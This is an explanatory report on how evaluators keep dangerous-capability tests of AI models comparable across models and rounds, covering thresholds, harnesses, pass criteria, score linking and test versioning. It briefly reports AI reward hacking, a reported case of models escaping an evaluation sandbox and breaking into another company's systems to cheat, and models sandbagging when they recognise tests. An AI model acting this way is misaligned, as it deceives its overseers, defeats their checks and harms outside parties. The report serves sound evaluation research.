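# Keeping Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Comparable Across AI Models and Evaluation Rounds

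## How evaluators decide that a model has a dangerous capability

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe, or could cause one on its own. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. AI developers run them on new models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Many developers have also published a frontier AI safety framework, a company policy that sets out which abilities would call for which safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, developers use the tests in much the same way under each framework, to establish whether a model has an ability they named beforehand and to inform what they do next.

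Evaluators repeat their tests when new models arrive. An evaluation round is one run of the tests, with the tasks, software and rules in force at the time. Successive rounds show a trend only if they measure the same thing in the same way. Otherwise, a failure by last year's model and a pass by this year's don't establish that models have become more dangerous. Evaluators make many choices in turning a concern into a test and reporting the result, and they can change any of them between rounds.

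### From a feared harm to a verdict

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a decision somebody has to make, such as whether to allow the release of an AI system. The decision-maker works out who might do harm with the system and in what circumstances, then which skill would make the critical difference, and then the level at which that skill becomes dangerous. In the paper's running example, the potential attacker is a software developer with no security training who works for a critical infrastructure operator and attacks it from inside. The developer can already program, so the critical skill is moving from one machine to the next inside the network. The threshold is a system whose code spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

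A harmless example makes the links easier to see. Suppose a guild of pastry cooks certifies anyone who can make good croissants in an exam. The guild fears that AI models will soon be able to coach complete beginners through the exam, which would make the certificate worthless. Holding a full exam with beginners for every new model would take weeks of kitchen time, so the guild writes the Croissant Test, a set of ten problems in which the model must diagnose and fix a failed batch. The guild runs two rounds of the test, half a year apart.

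| Link | Spring round | Autumn round |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Beginners pass the exam | Working bakers pass it without taking the course |
| Capability threshold | Advice as good as a second-year apprentice's | Advice as good as a teacher's |
| Proxy tasks | Ten written descriptions | Six of the old descriptions and four new photographs |
| Test conditions | One short answer, no web search | Web search and unlimited notes |
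| Pass criterion | Six of ten right | As many right as the median guild member |
| Score | 5, marked by a teacher | 7, marked by another AI model |
| Verdict | Below the threshold | Cannot rule out |

Every row differs between the two rounds, but the guild would still report that models went from five to seven on the Croissant Test. A reader can't tell from the two numbers how much of the rise came from better models. None of it may have, because the guild could test the same model in both rounds and fill in the table exactly as above.

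Deciding whether a capability is dangerous starts with the harm it could enable. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes impressive skills from dangerous ones. A skill is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, and which constraints hold someone back depends on the person. A novice lacks nearly everything the task requires, while an experienced practitioner may lack only the theory. The same advice helps them by different amounts, so an evaluation that switches from one group to the other measures something different, even if its name stays the same.

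A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Gekker and colleagues say that a threshold should track the threat and be reasonably convenient to measure, and that experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. "As good as a second-year apprentice" might meet these criteria if the evaluators have trained apprentices. Real thresholds take a similar form, such as giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help in making a weapon.

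Evaluators can't test weapon-making by having someone make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks whose results stand in for the dangerous ability. A set of tasks that together yield a score is called a task suite. The Frontier Model Forum describes one common way to choose the tasks, which is to ask specialists which step holds people back and then test whether the model removes that bottleneck. How well this works depends on whether the specialists guess the bottleneck correctly. For example, if beginners fail a baking guild's croissant exam mainly because their hands are slow and warm, a model could get full marks for ten written diagnoses of failed croissants without making the exam any easier for them.

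Test conditions can strongly affect a model's results. A model by itself only produces output such as text, so it needs additional software to search the web, run programs or keep notes. This software is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words). Two models' results are not directly comparable if one may write a single paragraph before it answers and the other may write forty pages.

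Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance by trying different prompts, adding tools, and sometimes training the model further. Too little of it makes a capable model look harmless. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it naive to conclude that outsiders won't manage real harm with a model on the basis alone that the developer's own testers can't do simulated harm with it, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Some evaluators also cut the model off from the internet for safety, as Gekker and colleagues note, whereas real attackers are generally online.

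Evaluators then apply a pass criterion, the rule for which results count as positive, to the model's score. This score, too, can mislead, because a model can raise it by cheating, also called reward hacking, which means exploiting the test environment or using forbidden strategies. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging task that rewarded a system for producing the same content as a certain file; the system deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. CSIS recounts a far more alarming case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained that way is worthless as a measure of the intended tasks, though the break-in is arguably better evidence of hacking ability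 than the test.

In the last step, evaluators decide whether the model has the dangerous capability. Developers usually publish their conclusion in a system card, a report released with the model that includes its safety evaluations. Readers may see a score and a conclusion there, but few of the choices that led from one to the other.

### Forms of pass criterion

Any criterion can produce false positives, where evaluators conclude that a model has a dangerous capability it lacks, and false negatives, where they miss one it has. Gekker and colleagues describe harms from both errors. A false negative can lead to a model's release without the safeguards it needs. An overly strict test produces false positives, which put needless limits on a useful model and may lead people to stop trusting the test before a real risk appears.

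A fixed score, such as six correct diagnoses out of ten, is the easiest criterion to check. It gives a false positive when a model reaches the score without having the skill. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. The model never touched the file, but it wrote out a command with the output it expected, and that output contained the right text. It had evidently seen the exercise in training. A grader that is too literal can cause false negatives. In a customer-service test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy that got the user a better result, but the test as written counted this as a failure. Pass/fail scoring also gives zero to a model that carries out 90% of a procedure and slips at the last step. That seems fair if the worry is a model acting alone, but quite misleading if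 the worry is a person who could do the last step herself.

Other criteria compare the model with people, requiring it, for example, to match the median expert or outperform a novice. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. How much such a result means depends on which experts were tested. If evaluators recruit tired experts who answer for a small fee outside their speciality, the model can beat them easily, and the result may be a false positive. If they recruit the top few specialists in the field and let them consult their notes, a model that could coach any beginner to competence may still fail, which is a false negative. Developers also lack a shared reference point, so two companies can both write "expert level" and mean different experts. *Open Problems in Frontier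 AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use differing baselines, including comparisons with human performance, when they judge how much risk a model adds.

An uplift study measures more directly how much a model could help someone cause harm. Evaluators give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as web search, then compare what the groups achieve. CSIS cites two results that show how much the measured uplift depends on the task. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 34% of the model group did, and if 50% had succeeded, about 82%. In the other study, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025,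 researchers found that model access had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage procedure.

The two findings are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks. An evaluator whose threshold concerned laboratory work would risk a false positive by treating the written result as proof that a model had met it. Relying on the laboratory result could instead produce a false negative. "No significant effect" means that the trial did not detect a difference beyond what chance could plausibly produce, and a trial of that size can miss a modest but real effect. The result also doesn't show what effect later models would have.

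Often no single score is decisive, and the developer asks experts to weigh all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes the general practice as combining test results with expert judgement and broader context. An expert can notice that an answer is correct but useless to a beginner, which checking it against an answer key would miss. But experts can also produce a false positive by mistaking fluency for competence, or a false negative by dismissing advice as elementary when a beginner would need it. The members of the panel may also change between rounds. Gekker and colleagues would rather have experts debate the threshold while designing the test than debate the results.

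"Cannot rule out" differs from all of these because it shifts the burden of proof. Shah and colleagues write that the tests usually aim to show inability. The developer ties each capability threshold to a concrete score, and a model that stays below that score needs no safeguards against the corresponding misuse. A rule-out is a finding that the model is clearly below the threshold. When the evidence doesn't support that finding, the developer may say that it cannot rule the ability out and add safeguards as a precaution. This statement describes the evidence, so it can be true even of a model that lacks the ability. A false positive is then an unnecessary safeguard, or a reader taking "cannot rule out" to mean "has". A false negative is a mistaken rule-out, which can happen when elicitation is weak.

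The verdict can also change because of the test. Once a suite is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them, a high score can't show that a model is below a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes another way to rule out a dangerous capability, which is to show that a new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks (standardised tests) than an older model that the developer already judged safe enough to release. This takes little work and is probably sensible for weaker models. But the safety argument then depends entirely on the comparison between rounds, so if a change of harness lowers the new model's scores, evaluators could clear a model that is actually stronger than the older one.

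### Ten attempts at a 30% task

Even with the task, the harness and the model all held still, the criterion can decide the verdict by itself. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, each attempt independent of the others, and evaluators give it ten. The chance that it fails every time is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. So it meets the criterion "at least one success" with probability 97%. For "at least six successes" one adds up the chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine and ten:

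$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.047$$

That is about 5%. Under one rule the model almost certainly has the capability, and under the other it almost certainly doesn't.

To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a success rate of about 7% if the rule is "at least one success" in ten attempts, and about 55% if it is "at least six." Anthropic's guide uses the standard labels pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, the most lenient rule, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed, the strictest. With ten attempts at a 30% success rate, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is roughly six in a million.

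The number of attempts also affects the result, and is easier to overlook. With three attempts instead of ten, the same model achieves at least one success only 66% of the time. A developer could keep the "at least one success" criterion from one round to the next but raise the number of attempts from three to ten, making a fairly uncertain pass nearly certain.

Whether evaluators should require one success or reliable success depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry without losing anything, and who sees at once whether a program worked, needs only one success, but someone who would use up a month's materials on each failure, or get caught, needs reliability. Gekker and colleagues similarly say that whether a model that solves 5% of the tasks in a suite is dangerous depends on the threat and can't be determined from the percentage alone.

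The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same 30% chance of success. If the ten attempts are at ten different tasks, the model might always solve the same three and never the other seven. It would then always meet "at least one" and never meet "at least six", although its average would still be 30%.

### How many developers state measurable thresholds

Developers mostly don't define their thresholds in measurable terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. The researchers marked each framework against 65 weighted criteria, derived from practice in industries such as aviation and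 nuclear power. Each criterion could receive 0% (no mention), 10% (barely acknowledged), 25% (partially addressed), 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. One of two researchers gave the first mark on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the marks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One of the 65 criteria asks whether the company defines quantitative thresholds for all the risks it covers. No company got more than 25%.

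| Mark for quantitative capability thresholds | Companies |
|---|---|
| 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere |

Four of the twelve give measurable thresholds in part, four barely touch on them, and four have none. Thresholds described in words scored higher, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at 50%, though Stelling and colleagues criticize phrases like "meaningful uplift" for not specifying how much is meaningful. Their example of a numerical threshold is OpenAI's for AI self-improvement, which is met when models improve by a generation (on the scale of the step from o1 to o3) "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustain that pace for several months. This specifies the speed, but someone must still decide what counts as a generation. The threshold also isn't a test score, so evaluators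 would need proxy tasks and a pass criterion before they could apply it to a model.

The marks reflect whether a company states a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a precise threshold set far too high would score well. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it marked, G42's. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The most relevant limit here is that they read only the frameworks, not system cards, so a company with 0% may well have used a numerical pass criterion in its actual tests and published it. But that criterion is set in one round's report, and the company can change it in the next round without changing its framework.

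Scores for elicitation vary similarly. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its testing effort would match that of real attackers, and five companies scored zero. Companies also change their frameworks. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 merged them into one definition. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

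## What makes results from two evaluations comparable

Outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4's cyber scores influenced xAI's decision to drop its draft thresholds. This doubt wouldn't arise if companies set their pass criteria before seeing any results and kept to them.

### Fixing the pass criterion in advance

Someone who picks a criterion after seeing the score can, even in good faith, pick one that gives a convenient verdict. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the British testing company Apollo Research, says in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024) that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting tests short to stay in the race. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe a possible case in which testers dismiss an early warning as a false positive, put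 their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, and add new tests that support it.

Readers also need to know which results would have indicated a dangerous capability. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticizes OpenAI for not saying which results would have changed its conclusion that its models couldn't give novices meaningful help with biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model had matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of four biology tests, and had scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation. OpenAI may still have been right, since a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. But if these scores don't count against OpenAI's conclusion, it's hard to see what scores on the same tests would.

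Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to fix a numerical criterion and also to publish and justify the assumptions that connect it to the danger. One assumption is that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task. Suppose the proxy task is to find a flaw in a program by reading its code, and a later model reads code poorly but finds flaws by trying millions of inputs. The model would fail the unchanged criterion, and evaluators would wrongly rule out the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify this assumption for human misuse, if evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as attackers do. They see no way to justify it for models acting on their own, which might take routes no human would. They also want regulators to be able to halt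 development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, a power few developers would accept at present.

The usual objection to fixing a criterion in advance is that it goes out of date. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate a suite's shelf life, because models overtake benchmarks quickly. They also consider it often unfeasible to define every threat before testing starts, so they expect evaluators to keep refining their threat models. If experts learn that novices get stuck at a different step from the one they had guessed, an evaluator who keeps the old criterion gets comparable results about the wrong step. Focusing too closely on one fixed threshold is also risky. Bova and colleagues point out that if evaluators set the threshold too high, serious harm can happen below it while everyone waits for a model to cross it.

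Anthropic once promised to set its evaluation criteria one level ahead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and stated, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." After the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, critics accused it of breaking the promise. Anthropic's side denied this. The policy then in force named two higher thresholds, CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated AI research. The company had tested Opus 4 against both before release, ruled out that it had reached either, and described the tests in the system card.

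The critics answered that Anthropic had left the safeguards for CBRN-4 to a future policy update, and that AI R&D-4, despite its number, called only for ASL-3 safeguards. They also pointed to a passage in which Anthropic said it had decided not to keep the commitment to define each level's evaluations one level ahead.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have improvised its verdict on Opus 4, since it had thresholds and tested against them before release. But it gave up lead time, which is useful because nobody can tailor a criterion to a model that doesn't exist yet. The renumbering of thresholds also affects comparisons. One critic suspected that Anthropic had taken its nearest threshold for AI research from October 2024 and moved it up a level. If so, two findings that a model is below "the next level" may refer to different capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary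 on the policy's 2026 version, the blogger Zvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time. The same flexibility lets Anthropic drop a test as soon as it knows the test is bad.

Evaluators can get most of the benefit of both approaches if they allow tests to change but write down beforehand how they will interpret the results. Bova and colleagues suggest that evaluators who add new tests near a threshold should register them with two predictions: the results they expect if their current estimate of danger is accurate, and the results they expect if it is biased. Evaluators can then draw a definite conclusion about the old tests from a surprising result. Without the predictions, evaluators who see danger rise steeply on new tests can't tell whether models have suddenly become more dangerous or the old tests had underestimated the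 danger.

Anthropic has since published advice on building evaluations, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company asks developers to define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell improvement from noise. Most of the advice concerns whether models respond safely rather than what they are able to do, but much of it also applies to dangerous-capability evaluations. For example, Anthropic warns that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. It also says it temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access, after incidents of its own.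 That was probably prudent, but it means a model tested before the pause and one tested during it may have worked under quite different conditions.

### Putting two tests on one scale

Suppose evaluators do everything right and still have to replace their tasks, because the old ones have become too easy. They can compare the two rounds by linking, a statistical conversion of scores from different tests to a common scale. The standard tool is item response theory, which psychometricians developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $d$, and only the gap between them matters:

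$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta-d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

Suppose model A scores 73% on tasks of difficulty 0, and model B scores 73% on tasks of difficulty 1. The scores are identical, but A's ability is 1 and B's is 2. A would score only 50% on B's tasks, and B would score 88% on A's.

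Psychometricians call this form the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists "test-free measurement" among the Rasch model's special properties, which means that if the model holds, the gap between A and B comes out the same whichever tasks one uses to measure it.

The example assumed that evaluators knew the difficulties. They couldn't work them out from two scores of 73% on two different tests, because two equally strong models on two equally hard tests would produce the same scores. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks, called anchor tasks, unchanged in both versions, so that they can measure separately how much the models improved and how much harder the test became. Suppose the anchors have difficulty 0, and A scored 73% on them in spring. In autumn, B scores 88% on the anchors and 73% on the new tasks. The anchor scores put B's ability at 2, one unit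 above A's. Since B scored only 73% on the new tasks, their difficulty must be 1.

Doing this well takes many anchors. With twenty anchors and one attempt at each, the one-unit gap between A and B has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of about 0.85. Evaluators would need about sixty anchors before the gap was twice its standard error. Anchors also become less useful as models improve. A model five units above them scores 99.3% and one six units above scores 99.8%, a difference too small to detect with a suite of reasonable size.

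A leaked anchor does more damage than noise because it biases results in one direction. Suppose B's training data contains the answers to half the anchors, so B always gets those right. Its anchor score rises from 88% to 94%, which raises its estimated ability from 2 to about 2.8. B now seems 1.8 units stronger than A, when the real difference is one unit. This error also distorts the difficulty estimates for the new tasks. B still scores 73% on them, so evaluators put their difficulty at about 1.8 and predict that A would score 32%, when it would really score 50%. If they later use these tasks as anchors for a third suite, a model that never saw a leaked answer will also seem 0.8 units too strong.

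Evaluators can detect leaks that affect only a few anchors by checking whether some anchors have become easier relative to the rest. But if every anchor has leaked, they all become easier at once, and this check can't distinguish the leak from a more capable model.

Linking also assumes that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. The baking guild's autumn test kept six written descriptions of failed croissants and added four photographs. A new model might be much better than its predecessor at interpreting pictures and no better at anything else. It would do as well as its predecessor on the six descriptions, so the anchors would show no improvement. An analyst using linking would then attribute its high score on the photographs to the photographs being easy.

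Anchors also don't help when the harness changes, because they can correct for harder questions only if models answer under the same conditions. If the autumn model has web search and the spring model didn't, it will probably do better on old and new tasks alike, and evaluators who link the scores will attribute the whole difference to the model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of linking on AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the total if every model had taken every test. The gaps don't matter much if enough models have taken several of the same tests, because those models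 serve as anchors. The researchers excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one thing to the Rasch model, a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means scores change quickly around the point where the two are equal. Epoch gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So gains of 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on another can reflect the same improvement.

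Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

This is one reason why an old model's value can change without anyone retesting it. Suppose that, before the pinning, the calculation puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 1, an older model at −0.5 and a newer one at 1.5. On the published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the older model gets 120 and the newer one 160. Then new results move GPT-5 to 1.1 in the calculation and leave the other three where they were. Epoch still has to publish 150 for GPT-5, so the 20 points between the two fixed models now cover 1.1 units instead of 1. The older model therefore rises to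 120.9 and the newer one falls to 157.3.

Values would move even without the pins, because Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. If a batch of new models does worse on a benchmark than their other results would suggest, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and so, slightly, does the estimated capability of every model that did well on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes such shifts as slight and adds that the company may also revisit the two pinned values. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had scored well on them yet. If so, the values of models that rank high because of those benchmarks may later fall. Values used to compare two models should come from the same edition of the index, because this year's value for a new model and last year's value for an old one are on slightly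 different scales.

Results also need enough links between them to be comparable. Anthropic has built its own version of the index using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary by hugobowne, Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, despite the shared name, because there are too few links between the internal and public results.

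Researchers also use such an index to look for an acceleration in AI progress, but it is a limited guide to dangerous abilities because it compresses everything a model can do into one number. Ho and colleagues found that the number predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, explaining 71% of the variation on average. Some models' scores consistently differ from the predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests images as well as text, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Epoch warns that a specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low value, so a low ECI can't rule out that a model is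 good at, say, designing toxins.

The index combines scores from Epoch's internal evaluations, which use consistent setups, with scores from outside. Ho and colleagues note that the outside scores generally come from different harnesses, and developers may publish only their best ones. Epoch reduces the effect of these problems by including results from its own tests and independent leaderboards.

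### One harness for all models, or the best one for each

Keeping the harness fixed across evaluations can hide a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work so that the model doesn't lose track of it. An evaluator who kept an old harness without compaction for the sake of comparability would have underestimated the model.

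OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) addresses this by listing three kinds of claim an evaluator might want to make and a suitable setup for each.

| Claim | Suitable setup | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this when testers draw out its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a credible stand-in |
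| Model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a standard set chosen beforehand | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount | The attack strategy, its budget and the safeguards in place |

One setup can't do both of the jobs in the first two rows. Suppose a shared harness gives last year's model 40% and this year's 45%. With compaction, the new model reaches 70%, while the old one can't use it and stays at 40%. An evaluator could truthfully report an improvement of five points or of thirty. If the danger threshold is 60%, only the second setup reveals that the new model has crossed it. But if this year's testers are better at building harnesses, and nobody gave last year's model the same help, the thirty-point gain may reflect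 the testers' skill more than the model's improvement.

Results also depend on the token budget. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as performance under that harness and budget, and call it a lower bound if they have pushed elicitation as far as they can. That wording makes it harder to rule out a capability, which seems right because a lower bound doesn't show that the model can do no more.

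OpenAI cites METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, as an example of using a well-chosen fixed setup. When METR changed its task suite and software, it retested models under the new setup. For comparisons between coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a shared harness. OpenAI has a strong incentive to make its models work well in Codex, so a comparison on Codex alone could favour them, even if Codex is a good harness. Using several standard harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

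Results are harder to compare when more software surrounds the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that going from a model to a system to several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the result.

If evaluators can run both, they should probably use a fixed harness to track change over time and the best available harness to judge how dangerous a model is, and label which score came from which. If they can run only one, the choice depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company about to release a model needs the best available harness, because it has to know what attackers could get out of the model and can do without a comparison to earlier results.

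### When detection rates change between rounds

Bova and colleagues' formal model makes it possible to put numbers on what happens when testing itself improves or deteriorates. They place all dangers on one scale, $y$, from mild to severe. A model has a true danger level $y_t$, and evaluators report the highest level $\hat y$ at which a test detects something. Tests can miss a danger but never invent one. How good they are around each level is given by a detection rate $r(y)$, and the chance that the evaluators report no more than $\hat y$ is

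$$F(\hat y)=\exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Evaluators get a low estimate only if every test between that estimate and the true level misses. If the detection rate is a constant $k$, the integral is $k(y_t-\hat y)$, and the average estimate soon settles at about $1/k$ below the true level. So evaluators always underestimate danger, but by less when their tests are better.

In the paper's first illustration, danger rises by one level per step, and one suite has four times the detection rate of another. The better suite detects the crossing of a threshold after 0.5 steps on average. The weaker one takes 1.5 steps and has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If testing thins out one level above the threshold because evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, the weaker suite's chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%.

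The formula also shows what happens when the rate changes between rounds, if evaluators start afresh each time. As long as $k$ stays the same, the underestimate is about the same in both rounds and drops out when one subtracts the first result from the second. The trend is then right even though both estimates are too low. If $k$ changes from $k_1$ to $k_2$, the reported change is roughly

$$\Delta\hat y\approx\Delta y_t+\frac{1}{k_1}-\frac{1}{k_2}$$

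If the rate rises from 0.5 to 2 between rounds, reported danger rises by about 1.5 levels even if both rounds test the same model. If the rate falls from 2 to 0.5, a real rise of 1.5 levels does not show up in the results. The rate also affects verdicts, since a model one level above the threshold has a 39% chance of setting off the alarm at a rate of 0.5 and an 86% chance at a rate of 2.

A mediocre test suite that never changes is better for tracking trends than an excellent one that replaces it halfway through. To rule out a danger, however, evaluators should use the best tests they have, even if changing tests disrupts the trend.

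Keeping the test suite unchanged doesn't guarantee a constant detection rate. Bova and colleagues discuss models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. If models do this, the same tests will detect less as models get better at recognising them. The detection rate can also rise for a while, because a model may show a half-learned skill in only a few favourable settings but a mastered one nearly everywhere. Unchanged results on the same tests may therefore mean that dangerous capabilities haven't increased, or that they have increased along with the ability to hide them.

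The model is an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured $k$ for a real suite. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that real tests produce false positives and that real dangers don't fit neatly on one scale. The equation for the change between rounds has the same limitations, but it does show that a change in detection can look like a change in danger of any size, in either direction.

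### Backfilling and freezing

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made evaluations, gives each evaluation a version, such as 3-A, to show which results can be compared. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the number goes up when maintainers change something that can affect results, including the scoring, the dataset, the time limits or the prompts. The letter changes when they alter only how a user starts the test, for instance by renaming a setting. Results from 3-A are therefore comparable with results from 3-B, but may not be comparable with results from 4-B.

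The guide illustrates this with MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. A tester runs GPT-4o on version 3-A, upgrades the library, and runs GPT-5 on version 4-B, which is only a week newer. GPT-5 scores higher, but the changelog shows that the maintainers raised the time limit for each task to six minutes between the two versions, which might account for part or all of the gain.

The tester can repair the comparison by backfilling (running the old model again on the new version) or by freezing (installing the old version and running the new model on it). Doing both, together with the original runs, covers all four combinations of model and version. The scores are the guide's invented examples, with standard errors in brackets.

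| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 (0.061) | 0.920 (0.060) |
| GPT-5 | 0.940 (0.070) | 0.955 (0.044) |

The original comparison runs diagonally, from 0.909 to 0.955, and shows a gain of 4.6 points. Backfilling reduces the gain to 3.5 points, and freezing reduces it to 3.1. The guide's rule of thumb is to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise. All three gains are well within that range, so the tester still would not know which model is better after fixing the comparison.

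Backfilling is usually the better choice if the old version was faulty, since there's little point in comparing two models on a broken test. But it takes more work when there are many old models, because the tester has to rerun every one, and it can't be done for a model that its developer has withdrawn. Freezing requires only one run per new model, but it preserves every known fault, and the frozen version will eventually become saturated as models improve.

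The version number doesn't cover everything. A tester who runs version 4 with ten times the token budget is still running version 4, so testers also need Anthropic's advice, as Ryan reports it, to document the full test configuration. Some tests can't be frozen at all, because part of them is stored elsewhere. Maintainers made version 3-A of MLE-bench skip a competition about recognising right whales because its data was no longer available. Reinstalling the older version's code would not restore that data.

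## Unchanged cyber tests given to successive models

Evaluators who build an entire test themselves can keep it unchanged without depending on anyone else's data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company's computer network, and asks successive leading models to attack it. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A model solves the range only if it completes all 32 steps, but AISI also publishes the average number of steps each model completes.

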